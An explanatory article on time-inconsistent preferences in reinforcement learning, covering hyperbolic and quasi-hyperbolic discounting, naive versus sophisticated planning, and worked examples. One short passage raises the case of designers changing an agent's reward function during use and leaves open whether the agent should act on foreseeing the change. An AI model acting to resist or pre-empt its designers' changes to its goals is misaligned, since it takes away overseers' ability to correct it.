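# Time-Inconsistent Preferences in Reinforcement Learning: Naive and Sophisticated Agents

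## How preferences come to conflict over time, and the ways to plan for it

An agent has time-inconsistent preferences if it will later want to abandon the plan it prefers today, even though it has learned nothing that the plan did not already allow for. Economists have studied this problem since the 1950s in how people save, spend and borrow. It also arises in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. The agent has to weigh rewards that arrive at different times, and its ranking of them may change as they get closer. Its designers may also change its reward function, the rule that scores its actions, after it has started work.

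A naive agent ignores the fact that its preferences will change. It makes the plan that looks best now, assumes that it will keep to it, and takes the first step. A sophisticated agent predicts what it will choose later and picks the action that is best given those choices. A precommitted agent carries out the plan that was best at the start, whatever it comes to prefer afterwards. Designers can also avoid the problem by giving the agent only preferences that never conflict, in which case all three kinds of agent act the same way. When preferences do conflict, the three can behave differently with as few as two successive decisions.

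### The preference reversal

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, give a standard illustration. Their agent multiplies each reward by 1/(1 + t), where t is the number of days until the reward arrives. Someone offers it either $100 in 30 days or $110 in 31 days. Its sums today are:

- $100 in 30 days: 100 × 1/31 ≈ 3.23
- $110 in 31 days: 110 × 1/32 ≈ 3.44

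So the agent prefers to wait for the $110. On day 30 it does the sums again. The $100 is now available at once and keeps its full weight, while the $110 is a day away and loses half:

- $100 now: 100 × 1 = 100
- $110 tomorrow: 110 × 1/2 = 55

On day 30, the agent takes the $100, even though the amounts and dates are unchanged and it has learned nothing new about either. Its preference changes well before then. With n days to go until the $100, the agent compares 100/(1 + n) with 110/(2 + n), which are equal at n = 9. It therefore prefers the $110 through day 20, is indifferent on day 21, and prefers the $100 from day 22 on.

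People show the same pattern. *General Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) cites the finding that many people would rather have $50 in three years and three weeks than $20 in three years, yet would rather have $20 now than $50 in three weeks.

### Three discount functions

An agent's discount function, d(t), is the weight it gives now to a reward t steps away, with d(0) = 1. Research in this field mostly uses three discount functions.

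Exponential discounting is the usual choice in reinforcement learning. It sets d(t) = γ^t, with γ between 0 and 1, so each further step of delay multiplies the weight by γ. Lattimore and Hutter mention one philosophical defence of it, which is that an agent should discount this way if it dies with probability 1 − γ at every step and cares about nothing after its death.

Hyperbolic discounting sets d(t) = 1/(1 + kt), where a larger k means more impatience. The agent choosing between the $100 and the $110 has k = 1. The weight falls steeply over the first few steps, then slowly. Many behavioural studies have found that this curve fits the choices of humans and other animals better than the exponential one.

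Quasi-hyperbolic discounting gives rewards the weights 1, βγ, βγ², βγ³ and so on. Every delayed reward is discounted exponentially by γ and reduced once more by the factor β. Marín-Solano and Navas (2009), in *Consumption and Portfolio Rules for Time-Inconsistent Investors*, trace the formula to the economists Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak in 1968. They also report that David Laibson, who brought it into wide use in the 1990s, thinks β for a one-year delay is well below 1, perhaps between one-half and two-thirds.

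Whether preferences reverse depends on the share of its weight that a reward keeps when it is delayed by one more step. An agent will wait one step for a 10% larger reward if that share is above 1/1.1, or about 91%.

| Discount function | Weights at delays 0, 1, 2, 3 | Share kept from delay 0 to 1 | Share kept from delay 30 to 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, γ = 0.95 | 1, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86 | 95% | 95% |
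| Hyperbolic, k = 1 | 1, 0.50, 0.33, 0.25 | 50% | 97% |
| Quasi-hyperbolic, β = 0.6, γ = 0.95 | 1, 0.57, 0.54, 0.51 | 57% | 95% |

The exponential agent waits for the $110 whether the $100 is available immediately or both rewards are a month away. With a γ of 0.9, it would take the $100 in both cases, which is less patient but just as consistent. The hyperbolic and quasi-hyperbolic agents plan to wait for the $110 when both rewards are a month away, but take the $100 when it is available immediately.

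Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, call a discount function temporally consistent if an agent that prefers one reward stream to another when both begin now also prefers it when both begin n steps from now, for every pair of streams and every n. Only exponential discounting meets this condition, including the limiting case γ = 1, in which the agent does not discount. Strotz (1956), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, first proved this result. He explained that if the relative importance of 1957 and 1958 is the same in 1957 as it was in 1956, a person will still choose in 1957 the division between the two years that he chose in 1956.

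The result holds only if the agent applies the same curve afresh at each step, measuring delay from the present. Strotz noted that the weight an agent gives a date can also depend on the calendar date itself. A man may value champagne next September 26 differently because of how far away the day is, or because it is his birthday. The weight he gives his birthday does not change as the date approaches, so it causes no reversal. Preferences can therefore be consistent without being exponential if the weights depend on calendar dates rather than on delay.

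### Conflict without discounting

An agent can come to reject its own plan even without discounting. *Here, there and everywhere* (Possamaï and Rodriguez Polo, 2026) distinguishes three causes of time inconsistency: non-exponential discounting, objectives that are nonlinear in an expected value, and preferences with a parameter that the agent resets to its current state.

The usual example of a nonlinear objective comes from finance. Björk, Khapko and Murgoci (2016), in *Time Inconsistent Stochastic Control in Continuous Time*, analyse an investor who maximises expected final wealth minus a penalty proportional to its variance. The variance of X is E[X²] − (E[X])². Today's expectation of final wealth is the average of the expectations the investor may have tomorrow, so one can compute it backwards, a step at a time. The squared expectation in the second term can't be computed by the same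 averaging, because the square of an average is not the average of the squares.

A single coin toss can make an agent's preferences conflict over time. Suppose tails gives a payoff of 0, and after heads the agent may take either 4 or 2. It values a plan at its mean payoff minus half the variance. Before the toss, the plan "if heads, take 4" has mean 2 and variance 4, so its value is 0. The plan "if heads, take 2" has mean 1 and variance 1, so its value is 0.5, and the agent adopts it. If the coin then comes up heads, neither option has any variance, so the agent prefers to take 4. Learning the result of the toss does not explain the change, because the plan already specified what to do after heads.

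Preferences can conflict over time when the objective contains a parameter that the agent resets to its current state. Björk and colleagues give an example by altering the linear-quadratic regulator, a textbook problem in which a controller uses effort to steer a noisy quantity. In their version, the controller tries to make the quantity finish close to its current value. If the quantity is 5, the controller plans to finish near 5. If noise then moves it to 8, the controller plans to finish near 8 and drops its earlier plan to bring the quantity back toward 5. Possamaï and Rodriguez Polo show that non-exponential discounting is a special case of this resetting. If the state includes the time, an agent that restarts its discount curve at each step is resetting a parameter to the current time.

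The remaining source of conflict, and the one most particular to artificial agents, is a designer replacing the reward function while the agent is in use. The agent ranks plans by the old function before the change and by the new one afterwards. If it knows of the change in advance, it knows that its later actions will serve a goal it does not have now. Whether it should act on that knowledge is a separate question. The framework in *Time-Inconsistent MDPs with Entropy Regularization* (Cao and Wang, 2026) can describe this case because it allows the size of a reward to depend on the time and state in which the reward arrives, and also on the time and state from which the agent evaluates it.

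All these cases violate what control theorists call the Bellman principle, which is that if a plan is optimal at the outset, the rest of it remains optimal at every later point. Most methods for computing good behaviour rely on this principle. They solve the last decision first and work backwards, treating each later solution as settled.

### The decision problem and two learning rules

Reinforcement learning usually models the agent's situation as a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state for a given state and action, a distribution over starting states, a reward function R and a discount rate γ. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. Skalse and Abate keep everything in this list except γ, which they replace with an arbitrary discount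 function d.

A policy π is a rule for choosing actions. In general, it can depend on the whole history of states and actions. If it depends only on the current state, it is stationary. The value V^π(s) is the expected total discounted reward when the agent starts in state s and follows π. The Q-value Q^π(s, a) is the same expectation when the agent first takes action a in state s and then follows π.

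Under exponential discounting, values and Q-values fit together in a simple recursion:

Q^π(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + γ V^π(s′) ]

Here s′ is the next state. The recursion works because multiplying the value the agent will assign to tomorrow's state tomorrow by γ gives that state's value today. Hyperbolic discounting has no single factor that does this. With k = 1, the next two rewards after today's have weights 1/2 and 1/3 today, but 1 and 1/2 tomorrow, so tomorrow's weights would have to be multiplied by 1/2 and 2/3 respectively to give today's. The sum of the hyperbolic weights, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, also grows without limit, so a constant reward that never stops has no finite value. For this reason Skalse and Abate state most of their results for episodic MDPs, which are certain to end within a fixed number of steps.

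An agent that does not know the transition function has to estimate Q-values from experience. Suppose that it takes action a in state s, receives reward r, arrives in s′ and there chooses its next action a′. Q-learning and SARSA, two of the oldest learning rules in the field, both move the stored estimate Q(s, a) a fraction α of the way towards a target:

| Rule | Update after one step |
|---|---|
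| Q-learning | Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ · max over b of Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a) ] |
| SARSA | Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ · Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ] |

SARSA is named after the items in its update: state, action, reward, state, action. Its update rule differs from Q-learning's only in how it values the next state. Q-learning uses the estimate for the best action available there, while SARSA uses the estimate for the action the agent actually takes. These actions often differ because a learning agent must sometimes try actions that look inferior. Suppose s′ has two actions, with estimates of 10 and 2, r is 0, γ is 0.9, and the agent tries the second action. The target is then 9 for Q-learning and 1.8 for SARSA.

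Q-learning thus assumes a next action that the agent may not take. In this respect it resembles a naive planner, while SARSA resembles a sophisticated one. But both rules discount by a constant γ, so the agent's preferences do not conflict over time and it has no conflict to be naive or sophisticated about. Showing whether the resemblance holds under hyperbolic discounting requires a separate argument.

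### The gym

Skalse and Abate illustrate the ways of planning with a three-state MDP. At the entrance of a gym, an agent can buy a membership, with reward −1, or go home, with reward 0. If it buys, it moves inside, where it can exercise, with reward −16, or go home, with reward 0. If it exercises, it then enjoys the benefits, with reward 30, and the episode ends. The agent discounts hyperbolically with d(t) = 1/(1 + t), so it weights rewards now, one step ahead and two steps ahead by 1, 1/2 and 1/3.

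From the entrance, the agent values the possible courses as follows:

- go home: 0
- buy, then go home: −1
- buy, exercise, enjoy: −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = −1 − 8 + 10 = +1

The full plan is the best. Once the agent is inside, the price of the membership is behind it and the effort is immediate:

- go home: 0
- exercise, enjoy: −16 + 30/2 = −16 + 15 = −1

Going home is now the better choice. When the agent made the plan, the benefit had a third of the weight of an immediate reward, and the effort had half. One step later, the effort's weight has doubled, while the benefit's has grown by only 50%.

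| Agent | At the entrance | Inside | Value of the outcome, seen from the entrance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolute | buys | exercises | +1 |
| Naive | buys | goes home | −1 |
| Sophisticated | goes home | (never gets there) | 0 |

Skalse and Abate call an agent resolute if it keeps to its first plan by choice, whereas a precommitted agent is bound to the plan, for example by a gym that locks its doors until the session is over. The naive agent buys the membership for the same reason as these agents but then doesn't use it. This is the worst outcome as judged from the entrance, even though each choice was the best available by the agent's preferences at the time. The sophisticated agent works out that it would go home once inside, so its only options are to go home immediately, worth 0, or to pay for a membership it won't use, worth −1.

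The right-hand column of the table ranks the resolute agent highest because it uses the values the agent holds at the entrance. Once inside, the agent sees exercising as a loss of 1 and would reverse the ranking. Skalse and Abate therefore do not declare any of the policies correct. Each is a reasonable way to extend the idea of an optimal policy to agents for which, strictly speaking, no such policy exists. In practice, as Cao and Wang observe, most reinforcement learning algorithms for non-exponential discounting compute the precommitted policy. *Deterministic Policy Gradient for Learning Equilibrium in Time-Inconsistent Control Problems* (2026) describes progress on learning the sophisticated policy in continuous time as very limited.

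Both types of agent are much older than reinforcement learning. Strotz imagined a consumer who spreads a fixed stock of goods over time and reconsiders the plan as he goes. If the consumer does not notice that he keeps overturning his plans, Strotz called him a spendthrift. If he does notice, he can either precommit his future behaviour or look for "the best plan among those that he will actually follow", which Strotz called consistent planning. The names naive and sophisticated apparently come from Pollak, according to *Management of a Capital Stock by Strotz's Naive Planner* (Tyson, 2007). Pollak's 1968 paper also showed that Strotz had miscalculated what the consistent planner would do, and gave the right answer for a consumer with logarithmic utility.

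### Exact definitions

The formal definitions need one more piece of notation. Let h be the history so far and |h| the number of steps in it. Let V^π(h; n) be the expected discounted reward from following π after h if the agent counts the next reward as n steps away, so that the coming rewards have weights d(n), d(n + 1), d(n + 2) and so on. Lightly reworded, Skalse and Abate's definitions are these:

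- A policy π is resolute if, after every history h, no other policy π′ has a higher value V^π′(h; |h|).
- A policy π is naive if, after every history h, each action that it may take is also one that some policy maximising V(h; 0) may take.
- A policy π is sophisticated if, after every history h, each action that it may take has the highest Q^π(h, a), the Q-value when π itself chooses all later actions.

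Resolute and naive agents both look for the best plan from their current state, but the resolute agent measures delays from the start of the episode, while the naive agent measures them from the present. Inside the gym, one step after the entrance, the resolute agent still values exercising at −16/2 + 30/3 = +2, so it stays. The naive agent values it at −16/1 + 30/2 = −1, so it leaves.

Like the naive agent, the sophisticated agent measures delay from the present each time it decides. But the naive agent assumes that it will later follow whichever policy looks best now, while the sophisticated agent assumes that it will follow π. Because π appears on both sides of the definition, a sophisticated policy is a best response to itself. Cao and Wang impose the same condition, which they call equilibrium: no present self gains by departing from the policy for one step, given that later selves follow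 it.

Every episodic MDP has at least one deterministic policy of each type, whatever the discount function. Naive and sophisticated policies can also be stationary, but a resolute policy sometimes cannot. A resolute agent may have to act differently in the same state on its second step than on its fifth, because the weights it gives to rewards depend on how long ago it made its plan.

Evans and colleagues write naive and sophisticated agents as a single recursion. In a slightly simplified notation, the utility that an agent expects from action a in state s, at a delay of n steps from the present, is

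EU(s, a, n) = U(s, a)/(1 + kn) + E[ EU(s′, a′, n + 1) ]

where U(s, a) is the undiscounted reward and a′ is the action that the agent expects to take in the next state. To complete the recursion one has to say how the agent predicts a′. Let C(s, n) be the choice that an agent makes in state s when it treats that state as n steps away. Evans and colleagues make this choice slightly random, with better actions more probable, but one can read it as the choice of the best action.

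- Naive: a′ = C(s′, n + 1)
- Sophisticated: a′ = C(s′, 0)

The naive agent predicts its next choice by evaluating the options from the present, when that choice is still delayed, whereas the sophisticated agent evaluates them as it will when it makes the choice, at delay zero. Both agents act at delay zero, so only the sophisticated agent predicts its own choices correctly. In the short program that Evans and colleagues print for the naive agent, the difference is one argument of one function call, which is "delay+1" for the naive agent and would be 0 for the sophisticated agent.

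Both agents can run this recursion at the entrance of the gym. The naive agent predicts its choice inside by evaluating the options at delay 1. Exercising comes to −8 + 10 = +2 and going home to 0, so it predicts that it will exercise and values buying the membership at −1 + 2 = +1. The sophisticated agent predicts its choice by evaluating the options at delay 0. Exercising comes to −16 + 15 = −1 and going home to 0, so it predicts that it will go home and values buying at −1 + 0 = −1. Both agents weigh the consequences of the predicted choice from the entrance, at delay 1 and beyond. The sophisticated agent uses its later self's preferences only to forecast what that self will do.

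These distinctions disappear under exponential discounting. Skalse and Abate prove that in an MDP with d(t) = γ^t, for γ strictly between 0 and 1, any policy that is optimal, resolute, naive or sophisticated is also the other three. Counting the next reward as n steps away multiplies every value by γ^n, which doesn't change their order. A resolute agent, which counts from the start, therefore ranks its options the same way as a naive agent, which counts from now. This means the naive agent is correct to assume it will keep to its plan, and the sophisticated agent, which predicts its own behaviour correctly, predicts the same thing.

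The gym example gives the same result if the agent discounts exponentially. Exercising is worth −16 + 30γ from inside the gym and γ(−16 + 30γ) from the entrance, and these two values always have the same sign. If γ is above about 0.59, all three agents buy the membership and exercise. If γ is below that, all three go home immediately. This includes the range between 0.53 and 0.59, where exercising would be worthwhile for an agent already inside, but not by enough to cover the price of the membership. None of the agents buys a membership and leaves it unused at any value of γ.

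## The naive answer: plan as if preferences will not change

A naive agent scores an action by adding the reward it brings now to the value of the best continuation, as the agent weighs that continuation today. Skalse and Abate call this score the naive Q-value:

Q^N(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + max over π of V^π(s′; 1) ]

The 1 means that the rewards after the first have weights d(1), d(2), d(3) and so on. A policy is naive if and only if every action it takes has the highest naive Q-value in its state. To act on these values, the agent repeats four steps:

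1. Treat the present as delay zero.
2. Find the plan with the highest discounted reward from the current state.
3. Take the first action of that plan.
4. Discard the rest of the plan and start again in the new state.

Under exponential discounting, step 4 makes no difference, because the agent will find the same plan again.

Step 2 takes more work under hyperbolic discounting, because no single factor turns the value of a state tomorrow into its value today. The agent needs a separate value for each state at each delay. It can compute these values backwards from the end of the episode with the recursion that Evans and colleagues use for naive agents. *Beyond the Bellman Recursion* (Ko and Huh, 2026) attributes the difficulty to the fact that hyperbolic discounting is not multiplicative, so the weight for a long delay is not the product of the weights for its parts. With d(t) = 1/(1 + t),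 the weights for two one-step delays multiply to 1/4, but the weight for a two-step delay is 1/3.

### The case for naive planning

Skalse and Abate prove that the naive Q-value exists and is unique in every episodic MDP, whatever the discount function. By contrast, two sophisticated policies for the same problem can have different Q-values. A naive agent also doesn't have to predict its own later choices or know that its preferences will change. It does have to know how the world responds to its actions and how it currently weighs rewards.

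Many working programs already plan this way. A program that looks a fixed number of steps ahead, makes a move and then looks again has a discount function of 1 for rewards within its view and 0 for everything beyond. This function is not exponential, so the program's preferences can change over time in ways that conflict, but it plans each move as if they will not. Lattimore and Hutter point out that designers use such agents for all kinds of problems, particularly two-player games. Serious trouble seems to be rare in practice, and they presume this is because few strategic games have the sort of rewards that cause it. They also prove that nearly time-consistent discounting leads to policies that differ only slightly in value.

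Although the Q-value is unique, Lattimore and Hutter note that the value of the agent's behaviour can depend on how the agent breaks ties. Plans that tie for best at one moment have the same value at that moment, but the agent follows only the first step of each plan.

### Postponing for ever

Lattimore and Hutter construct a problem in which naive planning does as badly as possible. An agent moves along an endless chain and can leave at any step, with a reward of 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third, and so on. It gets no reward for moving to the next step or for anything it does after leaving. The agent gives full weight to the current reward and the next one, and ignores all later rewards.

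At the first step, the agent can leave with a reward of 1/2 or wait and leave with 2/3 at the next step, so it moves on, intending to leave then. At the second step, it compares 2/3 with 3/4 and moves on again. Because the next reward is always larger and the agent gives it the same weight as the current one, the agent never leaves and earns nothing.

Looking further ahead doesn't help. An agent that sees ten steps ahead plans to leave at the tenth, and after moving, it again plans to leave at the tenth step from its new position. An agent that sees only the current reward does better than the naive two-step and ten-step agents because it takes the 1/2 immediately. A sophisticated agent with the two-step view leaves by the second step because it foresees that moving on is useless if its next self will move on too.

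An exponential discounter leaves at a finite time. When the offer is n/(n + 1), waiting one more step is better only if γ(n + 1)/(n + 2) is larger, that is, if 1 − γ < 1/(n + 1)². The gain from waiting shrinks as the offers approach 1, while each step of delay reduces the reward's value by the same proportion. The agent can calculate in advance when it will stop, and it does stop then.

| Agent | Leaves with |
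|---|---|
| Sees only the current reward | 1/2 |
| Sees two or more steps, all at full weight | never leaves |
| Exponential, γ = 0.9 | 3/4 |
| Exponential, γ = 0.95 | 4/5 |
| Hyperbolic, k = 0.05, naive | 4/5 |

The last row shows that inconsistent preferences are not enough to cause endless postponement on this chain. The hyperbolic agent also replans at every step, but it discounts the next offer by about 5%, and by the fourth step the next offer is too small an improvement to make up for the discount. The agent with the fixed view does not discount a delay of one step. Endless postponement also requires a chain with no end. If the chain stopped after 100 offers, the agent with the fixed view would wait for the last one and receive 100/101, the largest reward available. Most games end, which may be another reason why planning this way works for game-playing programs.

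Naive planning can still lead to poor choices in a problem that ends. *Computational issues in time-inconsistent planning* (2014) models an agent that crosses a network of tasks, counting the cost of the next task in full and multiplying all later costs by β. At each node, it again chooses the route with the lowest total cost, counted this way. Suppose that β is 1/2 and that the agent can either finish a project directly at a cost of 5, or prepare at a cost of 1 and then finish at a cost of 6. The second route looks like 1 + 3 = 4, so the agent starts preparing. It then compares finishing immediately at a cost of 6 with putting off most of the remaining work, at a cost of 1 now and 9 later. Putting it off looks like 1 + 4.5 = 5.5, so the agent delays. Its total cost is 1 + 1 + 9 = 11, compared with 5 for the direct route. In the same model, an agent may also abandon a project halfway, as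 the naive agent does at the gym.

### Simulations with different discount functions

Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017), in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*, tested a replanning agent on a small problem with a recurring temptation. At each step, the agent could either take a reward of 4 or choose a second action, which led to a reward of 1,000 only after the agent had chosen it six times in a row. The agent knew exactly how the environment worked, so a lack of knowledge could not explain any odd behaviour. It planned by Monte Carlo tree search, which estimates the value of plans by simulating many of them. For exponential and hyperbolic discounting, it looked 10 steps ahead and ran 10,000 simulations.

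The researchers recorded the agent's plan at each step and counted an action as inconsistent if the previous step's plan had prescribed a different one. Each run lasted 200 steps.

| Discount function | Behaviour | Total reward | Inconsistent actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, γ up to 0.4 | takes the 4 every time | 792 | 0 |
| Exponential, γ from 0.6 | always goes for the 1,000 | 33,000 | 0 |
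| Hyperbolic, k below 1.8 | always goes for the 1,000 | 33,000 | 0 |
| Hyperbolic, k = 1.8 | takes the 4 every time, but plans to set out at the next step | 792 | 200 |
| Hyperbolic, k above 1.8 | takes the 4 every time | 792 | 0 |
| Power, weight t^(−1.01) at date t | takes the 4 at first, later goes for the 1,000 | 15,412 | 0 |

With γ = 0.5, the agent switched erratically between the two rewards. Lamont and colleagues attribute this to inaccuracy in the tree search when the options are close in value. The power discounter changed its behaviour after about 100 steps, but it was not inconsistent. Its weights depend on the date rather than on the delay, so it becomes more patient as it ages, and its earlier plans already account for this change.

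At k = 1.8 the agent procrastinated. At every step it planned to take the 4 once more and then set out for the 1,000. By exact calculation, however, setting out immediately is better. It is worth 1000/(1 + 1.8 × 5) = 100, while taking the 4 first is worth 4 + 1000/(1 + 1.8 × 6), or about 89. The discount function alone therefore can't explain the result, and the tree search or some other detail of the program must have contributed. Hyperbolic discounting alone can produce the same behaviour if the large reward is smaller. With 200 in place of 1,000, setting out immediately is worth 20, waiting one step about 20.9, and waiting two steps about 20.1. An exact planner would therefore plan to wait one step, and would make the same plan again at the next step.

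### Hyperbolic discounting in deep reinforcement learning

Deep reinforcement learning uses neural networks to estimate Q-values, usually with learning rules that need a constant γ. In *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019) keep these rules and still discount hyperbolically. Their agent learns Q-values for many values of γ at once and takes a weighted sum of them.

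This works because a hyperbolic curve is a mixture of exponential ones. The average of γ^t over all γ between 0 and 1 is 1/(1 + t), which is the hyperbolic weight for k = 1. For other values of k, one gives each γ the weight w(γ) = (1/k) γ^(1/k − 1). Integrating from 0 to 1 then gives

∫ w(γ) γ^t dγ = (1/k) ∫ γ^(1/k + t − 1) dγ = (1/k) / (1/k + t) = 1/(1 + kt)

The same mixture describes an agent that is uncertain how likely it is to survive each step. Since a policy's value is a weighted sum of expected rewards, the mixture carries over from weights to Q-values. For any fixed policy π, the hyperbolic Q-value is

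Q^π(s, a) = ∫ w(γ) Q^π_γ(s, a) dγ

where Q^π_γ is the ordinary Q-value of π with discount rate γ. A program can learn only finitely many of these, so Fedus and colleagues replaced the integral with a sum over a few values of γ. One network processed the state, and a separate small output layer for each γ estimated the Q-values.

Learning becomes unstable when γ is close to 1, so they also set a maximum. Cutting off the integral at a maximum G multiplies the hyperbolic curve by G^t, apart from a constant that does not affect choices. For their Atari agents that use many values of γ, they list ten values, a maximum of 0.99 and k = 0.01. With that maximum, a reward 100 steps away has about 18% of the weight of an immediate one, compared with 50% under true hyperbolic discounting, so much of the slow decline that distinguishes the hyperbolic curve is lost.

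Fedus and colleagues first tested the method in Pathworld, where an agent chooses one of several paths and follows it to the end. Path i has length i² and a reward of i, and on every step the agent risks dying, at a rate that varies between episodes. When its k matched the true distribution of risks, the hyperbolic agent estimated the values of the paths with a mean squared error of 0.002. The error was at least 0.566 for agents with a single γ. The test shows that the weighted sum is accurate, but it cannot distinguish a naive agent from a sophisticated one, because the agent makes only one decision and has no chance to reverse it later.

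They then added the method to Rainbow, a strong game-playing agent of the time, and ran it on 19 Atari games. The hyperbolic version scored higher than Rainbow in 14 of them. To find out why, they built a second version that learned the same set of Q-values but acted on the one with the largest γ, which is ordinary exponential discounting. It did nearly as well, and the difference was not significant. The improvement seems to have come from learning about many time scales at once, which gives the network more to learn from, rather than from acting on hyperbolic preferences. Over all 60 games, the exponential version beat Rainbow in 39 and lost in 18. Its score rose from 11,792 to 64,985 in *Seaquest* but fell from 21,591 to 889 in *Private Eye*.

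### Which next action the components assume

The learning target for each of these Q-values depends on which next action is assumed. Fedus and colleagues do not state which one they use, and different choices lead to different agents. Their derivation requires all components to evaluate the same policy π, and their recursion for each component uses a next action drawn from π. But they describe the training as standard Q-learning, in which each component would use the action that is best by its own estimates.

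If each component uses its own best action, the components' values may be based on different futures. In the gym problem with k = 1, the values for γ above about 0.53 are based on the agent exercising once it is inside, and the others on it going home. Averaging them gives buying the membership a value of about +1.76. No policy can achieve this, because an agent that has bought the membership either exercises, for a total of +1, or goes home, for −1. The average is never lower than the value of the best single plan, but it can be higher, and the excess can change what the agent does. If the membership cost 2.5 instead of 1, buying it and exercising would be worth −0.5, and naive, sophisticated and resolute agents would all go home without buying it. The agent with separate best actions would value buying at about +0.26, so it would buy the membership and then go home once inside.

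If all components instead use the action that the combined agent will actually take, their sum is the true hyperbolic value of the agent's own policy. An agent that maximises this value is sophisticated. Each component's value is then calculated with the agent going home once inside, so buying is worth −1 and the agent stays out. For the exact naive value, all components would have to use the later actions of the plan that looks best from the entrance. The agent will not take those actions when it gets there, and a single table of Q-values for each γ cannot store values for both the plan and the agent's actual behaviour.

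*Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) does specify a shared policy. Its agent also learns Q-values for several values of γ, but each target averages over the next actions the combined agent would take. The agent learns separate weights for each state by fitting the combined values to undiscounted reward, rather than using hyperbolic weights. Sharing a policy does not restore the usual recursion, though. *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2* (2018) considers an agent that maximises a weighted sum of two values with different discount rates, and notes that its policy no longer has a single value function of the standard recursive form.

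### What later work found

Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, objected that the value function and policy of Fedus and colleagues do not change with time, and so cannot model preference reversals. This objection matters if the agent is meant to keep to its first plan, but it matters less if the agent is naive, because a stationary policy is enough for a naive agent.

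Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026), in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, raise the same objection and test a remedy. They make each component's weight proportional to w(γ)γ^t, where t is the time since the start of the episode. If the components for γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.5 start with equal weights, the first has about 357 times the weight of the second after ten steps. The agent therefore keeps measuring delay from the start of the episode, as a precommitted agent does.

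This agent scored higher than the fixed-weight version in 39 of 50 Atari games, with three runs per game and a median improvement of 18%. Part of the gain came from giving the network the current time as an input. When Moghimi and colleagues gave the fixed-weight agent the same input, this agent still scored higher in 33 games, but its median advantage fell to 8%. It also outscored an ordinary exponential agent with γ = 0.99 in 40 games.

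These scores measure game rewards, clipped to a standard range, not the hyperbolically discounted value that the agents were trying to maximise. The changing weights also make an agent more patient as a game goes on, which could raise its score even if keeping to a plan has no benefit in itself. The comparison is therefore good evidence that restarting the discount curve at every step lowers scores in Atari games, but weaker evidence about how much of that loss comes from the agent abandoning its plans.

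## The sophisticated answer: predict one's later choices and respond

A sophisticated agent treats its later selves as other decision-makers whose preferences it knows. Lattimore and Hutter describe its situation as a game with one player per time step, in which player t chooses only the action at step t. All the players face the same sequence of rewards, but each weighs it by the agent's discount function at that player's step.

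A policy is an equilibrium of this game if no player can gain by changing its own action while the others keep to the policy. The condition must hold after every history, including those the policy would never lead to, which makes the equilibrium subgame perfect. The unreached histories matter because each player decides by predicting what would happen if it acted differently, and the prediction is reliable only if later players would have reason to act as predicted.

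If the problem has a last step, backward induction finds an equilibrium. The last player has no later choices to predict, so it takes the action it likes best. The player before it knows this choice and picks the best response to it, and so on back to the present.

### A task and a treat

Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin, in *Doing It Now or Later* (1999), apply this method to a person who goes to the cinema every Saturday. The films over the next four weeks are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13 to this person. β is 1/2 and there is no other discounting, so anything in a later week counts for half as much, however far away it is.

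In the first version, the person has to write a report on one of the four Saturdays and miss that week's film, which is worth 3, 5, 8 or 13 depending on the week.

| Week | Cost of writing now | Cost of waiting, as the naive person sees it | Naive choice | Cost of waiting, as the sophisticated person sees it | Sophisticated choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5/2 = 2.5 | waits | 5/2 = 2.5 | waits |
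| 2 | 5 | 8/2 = 4 | waits | 13/2 = 6.5 | writes |
| 3 | 8 | 13/2 = 6.5 | waits | 13/2 = 6.5 | (would wait) |
| 4 | 13 | none | writes | none | (would write) |

The sophisticated person reasons from the bottom row up. In week three, a cost of 13 a week away counts as only 6.5, less than the immediate cost of 8, so the person would wait. In week two, the person knows that waiting would lead to the cost of 13, and prefers the cost of 5 now. In week one, the person knows that the report will get written next week and leaves it until then. The naive person plans every week to write it the following Saturday, and ends up missing the best film.

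In the second version, the person has a ticket for only one of the four films.

| Week | Value of going now | Value of waiting, as the naive person sees it | Naive choice | Value of waiting, as the sophisticated person sees it | Sophisticated choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 13/2 = 6.5 | waits | 5/2 = 2.5 | goes |
| 2 | 5 | 13/2 = 6.5 | waits | 8/2 = 4 | (would go) |
| 3 | 8 | 13/2 = 6.5 | goes | 13/2 = 6.5 | (would go) |
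| 4 | 13 | none | (would go) | none | (would go) |

The naive person holds out for the film worth 13 until week three, then gives in and sees the one worth 8. The sophisticated person foresees that week-three choice, so waiting in week two is worth only 4 to them, and they would give in then too. The same reasoning applies in week one, so they use the ticket on the worst film.

Someone without the bias would write the report in week one and use the ticket in week four. The bias delays the task and brings the treat forward. A person who predicts their later choices acts earlier in both versions, because waiting looks worse once they know what their later selves will do with the extra time. Acting earlier helps when the task becomes more burdensome each week, but it hurts when the treat is improving.

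In the second version, sophistication harms the person even by their own biased preferences. In week one, they value seeing the week-three film, worth 8, at 4, which is more than the 3 that the sophisticated person gets. The selves of weeks two and three also prefer the naive outcome, and the self of week four gets nothing either way. Each self responds as well as it can to the others, yet none of them prefers the result.

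### Worst cases

In *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias*, Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan (2016) use the task network from *Computational issues in time-inconsistent planning* to compare an agent's total effort, without discounting, to the minimum needed to reach the goal. A sophisticated agent never expends more than 1/β times the minimum, however large the network, whereas a naive agent can expend a multiple that grows exponentially with the network's size.

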